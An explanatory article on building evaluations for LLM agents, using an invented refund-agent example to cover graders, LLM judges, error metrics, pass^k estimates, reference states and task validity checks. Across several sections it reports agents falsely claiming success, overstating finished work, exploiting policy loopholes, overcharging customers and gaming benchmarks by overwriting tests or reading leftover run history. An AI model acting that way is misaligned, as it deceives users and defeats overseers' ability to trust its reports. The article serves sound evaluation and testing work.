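# Designing evaluation baselines for LLM agents and when to use automated judges

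## What an agent evaluation consists of

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps. The model reads an instruction, calls a tool such as a database query or a web search, reads the result and chooses the next action, continuing until it stops. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look up information. An agent evaluation is a set of tests and a way to score them. Developers run evaluations to learn whether an agent works and whether a new version is better than the last.

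The resulting score depends on the tests and the scoring as much as on the agent. An agent can fail a badly written test despite doing everything right, or pass because of a scoring error despite achieving nothing. Much of the work is therefore checking the tests and the scorer before relying on the score. This includes deciding when a language model can do the scoring in place of a program or a person.

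### The parts

This discussion uses an invented example, in which an online shop has an agent that answers refund requests. The agent can look up orders in a database, read the shop's written policy, issue a refund, pass the conversation to an employee and write to the customer. Under the policy, the agent must verify the customer's identity, refuse refunds for items that arrived more than 30 days ago or are marked final sale, and get the customer's explicit confirmation before issuing a refund. It must pass requests for more than $100 to an employee.

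A *task* is one test, with a fixed starting state, an instruction and a success criterion. In one of the shop's tasks, the database lists a $54 kettle that arrived 12 days ago, and a second language model, playing the customer, asks for a refund. The agent succeeds if it follows the policy and the database ends up with one new refund of $54 against that order and no other change. In a companion task, the kettle arrived 45 days ago, and the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. The shop starts with a suite of 40 tasks and later extends it to 200.

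A *run* is one attempt by the agent at a task. Each run in the refund suite takes 12 steps, where a step is one message or tool call by the agent plus any response to it. With one run per task, the full suite yields 200 runs and 2,400 steps. The *trajectory* is the complete record of a run: messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. The *end state* is the state of the environment when the run stops. In the refund suite, this is the rows of the order database, regardless of what the agent told the customer. A *grader* is anything that scores a run. These terms vary between publications. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, uses "trial" for a run, "transcript" for a trajectory and "outcome" for the end state.

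The software that runs the tests is the *evaluation harness*. It resets the database before each run, gives the agent its instruction and tools, records the trajectory and calls the graders. The model also needs an *agent harness*, or *scaffold*, which turns the model's text into tool calls and feeds back the results. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5 passed 34% of them in one scaffold and 45% in another.

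Faults in the harness can be mistaken for faults in the agent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned the raw logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of cooperating agents. The model provider's content filter had cut 26 of the runs short, and in 25 of those the test script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who had earlier labelled these 25 runs had blamed an agent for each failure.

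### Why an agent is harder to grade than an answer

Comparing a single answer with a key is often enough to grade it. An agent's run is a sequence of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose the refund agent misreads the delivery date at step 3. Each later step may be sensible given that date, but the run still ends in a refund that the policy forbids.

Zhao and colleagues measured how long such mistakes stay hidden. In 1,184 failed command-line runs, with a median length of 27 steps, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs could no longer recover, and the first visible sign of a problem appeared at around step 16. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without any message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place before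 an error message appeared at step 23. The models date from 2025, so current ones may fail less often, but two people checked every label and the pattern held across quite different systems.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. The error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 68 of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. This support is weaker because a language model annotated the runs, and there are no figures for its agreement with people on the same protocol. Where people had labeled the decisive step, the model's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time.

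An agent can make a wrong step and still complete a run successfully. Among the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. It therefore matters whether a grader scores the result of the whole run (*outcome grading*) or each step within it (*step grading*), because the two methods can give different results for the same run and both be correct.

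Several paths can also be right. The refund agent may read the policy before or after it looks up the order, and it may ask the customer one question or three. Anthropic reports that evaluation designers tend to check for a particular sequence of tool calls, and that this makes tests brittle because agents regularly find valid routes the designers did not anticipate. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to book a flight in a customer-service test and found a loophole in the airline's policy that the test's designers had not foreseen. It failed the task as written, but Anthropic considers the result better for the customer, though the airline might disagree.

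An agent evaluation also includes the agent's own account of what it did, which can be false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, a benchmark (a public test suite) that checks the final database. One airline agent told a customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either. Of the failed runs, 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks ended with a false claim of success, or about one in ten of all runs in those two domains. Advani sorted the closing messages by text patterns, and a human check of 200 messages matched the sorting in 91.5% of cases. The patterns left roughly a fifth of the failures unclassified, so the true share could be higher.

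In the benchmark's telecom tasks, the share was only 3%. The simulated customer in those tasks can also check the state of the system, which may keep the agent's claims accurate, but Advani does not conclude this from a single domain.

Coding agents do the same thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) counts 235 claims that overstated success, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected. In one case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. After two tests passed, the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but for some tables its code exited before adding the indexes. A grader that takes the agent's final message as evidence will pass runs like these.

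### Programs, judges and people as graders

A *program grader* is a grader written as code. For the kettle task, it compares the refund table with the expected row and returns pass or fail. It is fast, cheap to run, and gives the same verdict each time on the same data, but it checks only what its author specified. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the customer-service benchmark that preceded τ²-bench, multiplies the results of two program checks, each worth 0 or 1. One checks whether the final database matches the one correct outcome, and the other checks whether the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as a refund amount. The paper points out that a run can pass both and still break the policy, for instance when the agent issues a return without asking the customer to confirm. The kettle task's grader would also miss this, because the refund row is the same whether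 or not the agent asked.

A *judge* is a language model used as a grader, a practice usually called "LLM-as-judge". It receives a *rubric*, which is a written list of criteria, along with all or part of the trajectory, and returns a verdict. A judge could read the kettle conversation and decide whether the customer really agreed to the refund, or whether the agent explained a refusal correctly. Both checks are awkward to express in code. But a judge costs more than a program, may give different verdicts on the same run, and makes errors that evaluators have to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that includes the United States, Britain and Japan. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative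 sample.

*Human graders* read the trajectory, look at the database and decide. An employee who knows the refund policy will notice things that aren't in any rubric. But people are slow and expensive, they sometimes disagree, and few would read 2,400 steps after every change to the agent. Anthropic uses them to calibrate the model-based graders and to check those graders occasionally afterwards. A *calibration set* is a set of runs that both people and the judge have graded.

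One task can have several graders. Anthropic describes a refund task with a rubric for tone and clarity, a check that the refund exists, a list of tool calls the agent must make, and a limit of ten turns. The designer must decide whether a run passes only when every grader passes, when a weighted total reaches a threshold, or under some mixture of the two. In the shop's suite, a run succeeds only if the database is right and the agent broke no rules. The evidence each check requires determines whether a program can do it or a judge is needed.

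### Measuring a grader's errors

Suppose careful reviewers have correctly determined that 50 of 100 runs of the refund agent succeeded. A judge grades the same runs.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run truly succeeded | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Run truly failed | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly successful runs that the judge passes, here 45 of 50, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of truly failed runs that it fails, 35 of 50, or 70%. *Precision* is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded, 45 of 60, or 75%, so one in four passes is wrong. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct, (45 + 35) / 100, or 80%.

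Some of that agreement would arise by luck. The judge passes 60% of runs and the reviewers pass 50%. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass a run 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time and both would fail it 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, which makes 50% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

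kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

The judge in the table also reports a success rate of 60% for an agent whose true rate is 50%, because it wrongly passes more runs than it wrongly fails. A developer who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct for this.

Precision, accuracy and kappa all change with the agent's success rate, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the agent succeeds in 90 runs of 100, the same judge passes 81 good runs and 3 bad ones. Precision rises to 96% and accuracy to 88%, while kappa falls to 0.47. If the agent succeeds in only 10 runs of 100, the judge passes 9 good runs and 27 bad ones, and precision falls to 25%. Accuracy alone is probably the most misleading of these figures. When the agent succeeds in 90 runs of 100, a grader that passes every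 run without reading it has an accuracy of 90%, higher than the judge's 88%, but a kappa of zero.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Agents vary from run to run, so a single pass rate leaves open how dependable the agent is. Two measures describe this. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If each run at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

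pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each run, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is about 42%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works. A shop whose agent talks to customers should use pass^3, because each customer gets one conversation and expects it to go right.

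In practice p is unknown, so pass^k and pass@k have to be estimated from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Yao and colleagues give unbiased estimates, averaged over tasks, of C(c, k) / C(n, k) for pass^k and 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) for pass@k. With 15 successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 455 / 1,140, or 39.9%, whereas cubing the observed success rate of 0.75 gives 42.2%.

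*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that putting the observed success rate into the formula for pass@k consistently underestimates it. Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k, because a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The error can be large when k is large. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7%, but this shortcut gives a pass^20 of 11.75%.

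In those 20-run results, the same model can also score very differently depending on the measure. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% in all 20 runs (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success rate and second on pass^20, so a team choosing by the average alone might pick a less dependable agent.

The 42% figure for a 75% agent holds for a whole suite only if every task has a 75% chance of success, and real tasks differ in difficulty. On *𝜏-knowledge*, Sierra's benchmark of customer support at a fictional bank, GPT-5.5 passes 37.4% of tasks on the first try. Raising 37.4% to the fourth power gives about 2%, but the measured pass^4 is 20.6%, because the agent succeeds nearly always on some tasks and almost never on others.

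If the shop runs each of the refund suite's 200 tasks once and 150 runs succeed, the agent may have a 75% chance of success on every task, which gives a pass^3 of 42%, or it may always succeed on 150 tasks and always fail the other 50, which gives a pass^3 of 75%. The shop would have to repeat the tasks to find out which.

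## End states, action sequences and subgoals as references

All these pass rates depend on what the shop counts as a success, which someone has to write down for each task.

### Known-good references and baseline scores

A *known-good reference* is a solution, end state, action sequence or label that someone has checked and that can serve as a grading standard. For the kettle task, it could be the expected refund row, the tool calls that lead to that row, or a list of subgoals such as verifying the customer and getting consent. A label is a verdict on a single run, and evaluators mostly use labels to test judges.

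A *baseline score* is the result that another agent, an earlier version or a person achieved on the same tasks. If last month's refund agent passed 140 of the 200 tasks and the new one passes 150, the baseline is 140. The comparison suggests an improvement, but it can't reveal errors in the references. If the expected refund is wrong in 20 tasks, both scores are inaccurate. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks that score agents against a baseline because nobody can supply the perfect answer, as in some machine-learning engineering tasks.

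Published answer keys can be wrong. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard lists faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench. Its page on the remaining 26 describes keys with the wrong passenger details and keys that include cancellations the policy forbids. An agent that followed the policy would fail such a task.

Anthropic recommends writing a *reference solution* for each task, meaning a working output that passes all the graders. This proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct answer. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), who built τ²-bench, automated this check for its telecom tasks. They assembled each task from small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode, and wrote functions to create each fault, repair it and test the result. A program creates the faults, applies the repairs and runs the tests to confirm that the task is solved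 once every repair is in place, and not before. These checks don't show that the policy permits the solution, so someone who knows the policy still has to read the solution.

### End states

To grade by end state, the harness starts with two identical copies of the database. It applies the reference solution to one and lets the agent work on the other. When the run stops, a program compares the two copies table by table, ignoring values that can differ between correct runs, such as a refund's ID number or timestamp. The same method works for files, comparing folders instead of tables.

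The reference has to include every state that a successful run could produce. Suppose the shop's policy lets customers choose between a card refund and store credit. A grader whose reference contains only the card refund will fail an agent that correctly issued the credit. The shop can list both end states, or it can write the choice into the simulated customer's instructions so that only one end state is correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found τ-bench tasks where a written assertion accepted a legitimate alternative but the database comparison penalised any change.

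Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking the parts of the state that should stay the same. An agent might refund the kettle and then cancel the customer's other order by mistake. This run would pass a query that only searches for a $54 refund but fail a comparison of the whole database.

Checking the state itself is safer than checking for a sign that usually accompanies it. CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security holes in websites, originally detected one kind of attack by searching the database log for a command called SLEEP. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even where the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%. The equivalent mistake in the refund suite would be to search the log for a refund request without checking that the refund exists.

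The telecom tasks in τ²-bench check assertions about the final state, such as "the customer's phone has service", instead of comparing the full state. An assertion accepts any state with the required property, so test writers don't have to list every acceptable state, but it doesn't detect damage elsewhere. The refund suite can use both an assertion that the order has exactly one refund of $54 and a comparison to check that no other row changed.

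### Action sequences

An action sequence is a list of the tool calls that a correct run makes, usually with their arguments. Google Cloud offers several ways to compare a run with such a list:

- *Exact match*: the run makes the same calls in the same order, and no others.
- *In-order match*: the run makes all the reference calls in the right order, but may make extra calls.
- *Any-order match*: the run makes all the reference calls, in any order, and may make extra calls.
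- *Precision*: the share of the run's calls that appear in the reference.
- *Recall*: the share of the reference's calls that appear in the run.

Precision here is a property of one run's tool calls, unlike the precision of a grader.

Suppose the reference for the kettle task has four calls: verify the customer, read the policy, open the order, issue the refund. In one run, the customer has lost the order number. The agent verifies the customer, lists their orders, opens the right one, reads the policy, gets the customer's consent and issues the refund. The run is correct, and its five tool calls score as follows.

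| Measure | Comparison with the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | One extra call, and a different order | 0 |
| In-order match | The agent read the policy after opening the order | 0 |
| Any-order match | All four reference calls are present | 1 |
| Precision | 4 of the run's 5 calls are in the reference | 0.80 |
| Recall | 4 of the 4 reference calls are in the run | 1.00 |

Even any-order match can reject a correct run. If the list of orders had already shown the price and delivery date, the agent could have skipped opening the order and still issued the correct refund. Any-order match would then fall to 0, and precision and recall to 0.75.

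Bad runs can also get perfect scores. An agent that makes the four reference calls in order but never asks the customer to confirm scores 1 on every measure in the table. This happens because the measures count only tool calls, and a request for confirmation would appear in the messages.

Tests sometimes need to check the exact order of an agent's actions. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, suggests its strict matching mode for sequences such as looking up a policy before authorising something. But a designer can require that one ordering without specifying the whole sequence. *MANTRA* (2026) generates tests that list required calls and constraints on their order. For the refund agent, a constraint might require it to verify the customer before issuing the refund, and the run with the lost order number would satisfy it. When *MANTRA* tested six models on 285 tasks, 76% of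 the failed checks were due to a missing call, either one that was required or one that an ordering constraint depended on.

Calls that change state, such as issuing a refund, also matter much more than calls that only look something up. *SABER* (2025) compared τ-bench runs with their references and found that each additional deviation in the state-changing calls cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% in the airline tasks and 87% to 96% in the retail tasks, depending on the model. This is partly because τ-bench defines success largely by the final database, which only state-changing calls can alter. The result is still a good reason not to deduct points for an extra lookup.

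A grader can also work without a reference route. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) check whether each call could run when the agent made it. A call passes if the tool exists, the arguments are valid, and the database meets the tool's preconditions. This accepts any workable route, but a call that runs isn't necessarily right. For example, if the refund tool doesn't enforce the 30-day limit, a forbidden refund passes.

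### Subgoals

Subgoals break a task into results that a grader can check separately. In the kettle task, the agent has to verify the customer, find the right order, get explicit consent and issue one refund of $54. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) write each subgoal as a sentence, ask a judge several times whether the trajectory meets it, and take the majority verdict. Progress is the number of subgoals met divided by the total. An agent that does everything except issue the refund scores 0.75, while one that gives up immediately scores 0.

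Chong and colleagues give two ways to include speed in the score. One is the area under the curve of progress against conversation turns, which rewards early progress. The other divides final progress by the number of turns needed to reach it, which ignores how early the intermediate progress came. Suppose two runs both meet all four subgoals in four turns. One has progress of 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1 after successive turns, and the other has 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Joining the points with straight lines from zero gives areas of 2.5 and 1.5, but both runs average 0.25 progress per turn. Early progress is valuable in a web search, where finding the right page narrows the rest of the search. It matters less when an agent is booking a flight and a hotel, since either can come first.

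These scores are reliable only if an agent can't undo a subgoal once it has met it. If the refund agent issued the correct refund twice, its progress would stay at 1, so the grader also needs to check the end state.

Ordered subgoals have a different problem. Suppose an agent skips the identity check, the first of four subgoals, but does the rest correctly. It scores 0 of 4 if each subgoal counts only when all the earlier ones have succeeded, and 3 of 4 otherwise. A score of 0 gives no credit for the three correct subgoals, but 0.75 seems too high for a run in which the shop paid somebody it never identified. The shop should probably fail the run because of the identity check and keep the subgoal results for its developers.

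Even without strict ordering, one mistake can lower several subgoal scores. If the agent misreads the delivery date and wrongly refuses the refund, it never asks for consent or issues the refund. A developer looking at average scores might conclude that the agent is bad at getting consent, when its only mistake was misreading a date. The developer can avoid this by calculating each subgoal's success rate only over runs where the agent got far enough to attempt it.

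How often an agent recovers from an early failure depends heavily on its design. Rezaeian and colleagues measured this on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. An agent using Llama-4 Maverick, which wrote a plan and then followed it, succeeded in 148 runs (74%), including 138 in which it had first made an invalid call. It averaged 0.15 on a score that counts only the share of calls before the first invalid one. With GPT-5.4, an agent that followed a plan recovered in 88% of the runs where it made an invalid call, while an agent without a plan recovered in none of its 61 such runs. Removing all credit after the first error would therefore be badly wrong for the GPT-5.4 agent that followed a plan, although it would be roughly right for the one without a plan.

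### Grading the result or the path

Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People use an agent to get a result, such as a correct refund.
2. Many routes lead to that result, and a designer can't list them all in advance.
3. A grader that requires particular routes will therefore fail some correct runs.
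4. A grader can check the result directly, whatever the route.

The grader should therefore check the result and not the agent's route to it. The run with the lost order number supports the middle steps of this argument. Those steps become more important as agents improve, because a better agent finds more routes that the designer missed. The argument is weaker in assuming that people want only the result and that the result is easy to see.

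An agent can reach the right result by breaking the rules. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 review successful τ-bench runs by three models and judge whether the agent had also followed the policy, told the truth and respected the customer's wishes. Between 27% and 78% of these runs failed at least one check, depending on the model and domain. In one successful run, the agent told a customer that a cabin upgrade would cost $69 and, after the customer agreed, made a change that cost $209.

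The extra checks also changed the ranking. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61% on the benchmark's own measure, but when a success also had to pass the checks, Mistral-Large-3 scored 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 27%. The researchers read all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of the judge's findings, so the violations they found are well supported. The size of the range, however, depends on their rule that any violation disqualifies a run, which counts a wrong statement about baggage allowances as much as an unauthorised charge.

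The choice of rules matters even more in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) with a perfect τ²-bench score. The most common violation, with 449 of the 723 recorded instances, was messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time. That breaks the system's instructions, but few customers would care, so the 83% figure is weak evidence that agents reach good results by harmful means.

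End-state grading can also miss skipped steps that were required. A refund agent that never checks who is asking leaves the same refund row in the database as one that does. If the identity tool writes a record to the database, the grader can require that record, with an earlier time than the refund. This works well for steps that leave a trace in the database, but consent and an honest explanation of the policy leave none.

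Result grading also gives a run that fails at the last of its 12 steps the same zero as a run that fails at the first. This is right when the shop is deciding whether to release the agent, because neither customer got the refund. But it doesn't help a developer fix the agent, and for that purpose Anthropic itself recommends partial credit. The shop can report subgoal progress next to the pass rate and still count every failed refund as a failure.

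These objections justify checking parts of the agent's route, but not prescribing all of it. The refund suite should require the correct end state, check the few steps that the policy requires or forbids, and leave everything else to the agent.

### Hard cases

The flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed is a hard case because none of the three forms of reference would have resolved how to grade it. The airline's policy in τ²-bench forbids changes to basic economy bookings, so the reference was a refusal and an unchanged reservation. But the policy also lets any passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights. The model worked out that it could upgrade the customer first and then change the flight. In other runs it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification.

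Anthropic has described this behaviour in two different ways. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)", but added that such cleverness could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. The system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model, says the route led to an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the customer paid for the upgrade but the airline presumably had a commercial reason for the restriction.

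A required action sequence or a "refuses the change" subgoal would also have failed the run, because both are based on the same assumption that refusal is the only correct answer. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether that is true. If the airline accepts the upgrade route, the reference needs a second acceptable end state, with the new flight, the higher cabin and the payment. If it doesn't, the policy should forbid every route to a changed flight. When Anthropic added wording to that effect, the model stopped using the loopholes.

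After Anthropic corrected the airline tasks for these loopholes and for other faults in setup and grading, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and the older Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70% to 77.4%. The gap between the two models grew from almost nothing to about ten percentage points. The published figures don't separate the loopholes from the other corrections, so we can't tell how much of that gap came from creative routes.

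For refusal tasks, by contrast, the reference can be too easy to match. In the companion task, where the kettle arrived 45 days ago, the correct end state is an unchanged database, which even an agent that does nothing produces. An agent can also match it by accident. Cao and colleagues describe a customer with a family emergency who asked to cancel a ticket that the policy made non-cancellable. The agent offered to cancel it anyway, promised a $100 travel certificate that the policy didn't allow, and invented a replacement flight. The customer said yes, but the run passed because the simulated conversation ended before the agent changed the database.

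The reference for the 45-day kettle case should therefore require more than an unchanged database. The agent must look up the order, tell the customer the refund is refused, give the correct reason and promise nothing that the policy forbids. A program can check for the lookup, but an automated judge or a person must check the rest.

A research report has no single correct end state. Suppose the shop asks an agent to report on how competitors handle late returns. Two good reports might have few sentences in common, and experts could disagree about which is more complete. Anthropic suggests using different checks for different parts of the report. Where a question has one right answer, such as a competitor's return period in days, a program can compare the agent's answer with an answer key. For the rest, the evaluator can list the facts that any good report must cover, and check that the sources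 are authoritative and support each claim.

This reference is a set of unordered subgoals, and it goes out of date. If a competitor changes its return period next month, a correct report will be marked wrong, so each fact needs a date and somebody to recheck it. The reference also can't be used to decide which of two reports is better organised or more useful if both cover every subgoal. For that, the shop can have reviewers compare each new report with one from the previous version of the agent. The older report serves as a baseline, but it isn't known to be good.

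## Testing the task and its grader before scoring an agent

A task can have a correct reference solution and still be a bad test. The agent may lack a tool the solution uses, or the grader may pass an agent that did no work. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help evaluators find such faults. They based it on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, faults other researchers had reported, and their own experience building tests.

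### Task validity and outcome validity

The checklist is based on two conditions. *Task validity* means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill the evaluator wants to measure. *Outcome validity* means the grader records a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. If both hold, a pass is evidence of the skill and a failure is evidence against it.

| Fault | Condition broken | Example in the refund suite | Effect on the score |
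|---|---|---|---|
| A capable agent can't complete the task | Task validity | The customer's order is missing from the database | Too low |
| An agent without the skill can complete it | Task validity | A note in the order record gives the right decision | Too high |
| The grader fails a completed task | Outcome validity | The grader rejects store credit, which the policy allows | Too low |
| The grader passes an uncompleted task | Outcome validity | The grader looks for a refund request, not a refund | Too high |

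One suite can contain all four faults, and their effects on the average score can partly cancel out, so a plausible average doesn't show that the tasks are sound. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

### The tests in order

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, because a pilot with a real agent is hardly worth paying for while two employees still disagree about what the task means.

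Anthropic considers a task good when two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it and could pass it themselves. They should see only what the agent sees, because the agent can't meet a requirement that appears only in the grader. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to write a script. The instructions gave no file path, but the tests looked for the script at a particular one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar fault in a benchmark of real software problems. The tests for one task import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so many correct fixes fail.

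Expert reviewers can miss such faults. Three engineers had separately reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024.

The reference solution should then pass every grader in the agent's environment and under the agent's limits. Those limits should exceed what the solution needs, or a slow server could make a correct run fail. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired Terminal-Bench and raised its limits on time, memory and processors until each reference solution had at least 1.5 times what it needed. A task can still be faulty even if its reference solution passes. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) describes 580 customer-service tasks whose reference solutions a program had replayed. People also reviewed all 580 tasks, and 101 needed correction.

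An agent that lacks the skill a task is meant to test should fail the task. The simplest such agent is a *do-nothing agent*, which returns an empty answer or takes no action. Zhu and colleagues found that it passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent using GPT-4o passed 35%. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the agent is supposed to refuse the request, and it can pass by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that prints the whole database passes 40% of the airline tasks, because a few graders search for a phrase anywhere in the reply.

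An agent can also score well by guessing. If the refund agent only has to grant or refuse, flipping a coin passes about half the tasks, and always refusing passes every refusal task. The remedy is to include both requests the agent should grant and requests it should refuse. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs each of 96 retail tasks that an agent must decline with the original, feasible version of the same request, so an agent that always refuses passes only one task in each pair. Anthropic warns that developers who only test whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything.

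The evaluator should also submit wrong answers that look right. KernelBench tests whether models can write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Its grader ran each kernel on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so it passed kernels that would fail on other layouts. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. Input choice matters even for ReLU, a simple function that returns 0 for any negative number, because a grader that tries only negative numbers will pass a program that always returns 0.

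The environment has to reset between runs. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Leftover files can also lower scores, for example when one run fills the disk and causes later runs to fail. An evaluator can check for this by running a task twice and comparing the two starting states, including files, logs and the database.

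The answers must be out of the agent's reach. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its test files where agents could overwrite them, so an agent could score 100% without completing any job. The problem is common. Wang, Li and colleagues got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any task (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026).

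Separating the agent from the scoring seems to reduce gaming of the evaluation. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on improving published machine-learning models. In a pilot with the original code and data, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for instance by reporting results on a favourable part of the test data. The researchers then withheld the test data and had a separate agent do the scoring. In the main experiment, auditing agents flagged no run for misconduct. The auditing agents had caught every known case from the pilot, which makes this result more credible.

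The last test is to run a pilot with a real agent and read the surprising runs, such as failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents consistently succeeded at one kind of attack. The attack was meant to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the agents could reach the server themselves. Closing that shortcut cut success rates by 10%. The checklist's fixes, including the one to the SLEEP check, reduced the benchmark's overestimate by 33 percentage points.

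### Repairs that raise scores

Faults in a task or its grader can also lower a good agent's score. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from the paper's code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later scored 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to fixes to the grading and tasks and to a less restrictive scaffold.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, separates these causes. Changing the scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%, and the repairs raised it from 78% to 95%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from the scaffold. That part was not a correction, because the original scaffold suited Opus 4.5 badly but worked better for the older Opus 4.1, which scored almost ten points higher in it than in the new one.

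The grading errors came from a reasonable method. The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. The range narrows as the three results get closer together, so when all three were identical, it shrank to a single number and the grader rejected answers that were off by a tiny amount. In Anthropic's example, an agent answered 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. This problem and some ambiguous instructions together affected eight tasks. The developers removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

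Nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents scored about 20%. Wrongly rejecting correct answers has little visible effect on scores when agents give few of them, so evaluators should repeat the tests when a much better agent becomes available.

Anthropic also describes faulty tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. The instruction was to optimise a program until it reached a stated score, but the grader accepted only higher scores. Claude lost points for following the instruction, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. Anthropic has an interest in this example because its own models lost points, but the fault is clear, and it is serious because it can rank a less obedient model above a more obedient one. A reference solution that stopped exactly at the stated score would have exposed the fault.

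### What a score of zero means

Anthropic advises that if a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, such as 100, the likeliest explanation is a broken task. Whether this is right depends on how often the agent would also score zero on sound tasks. Suppose a fraction b of the tasks are broken and impossible to pass, and the agent scores zero on a fraction z of the sound ones. Among all the tasks where it scores zero, the broken share is

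b / (b + (1 − b) × z)

If 10% of tasks are broken and a strong agent scores zero on 1% of the sound ones, 92% of its zeros come from broken tasks. If a weaker agent scores zero on 30% of the sound tasks, only 27% of its zeros come from broken ones. The number of runs also matters, because an agent with a 5% chance of success on each run of a task has a 36% chance of failing 20 runs in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of failing 100 in a row.

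OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. They found no serious fault in the other 40% or so, and the model was probably not good enough at those. The sample included tasks that o3 sometimes solved, so the share with serious faults may be higher among tasks it never solved.

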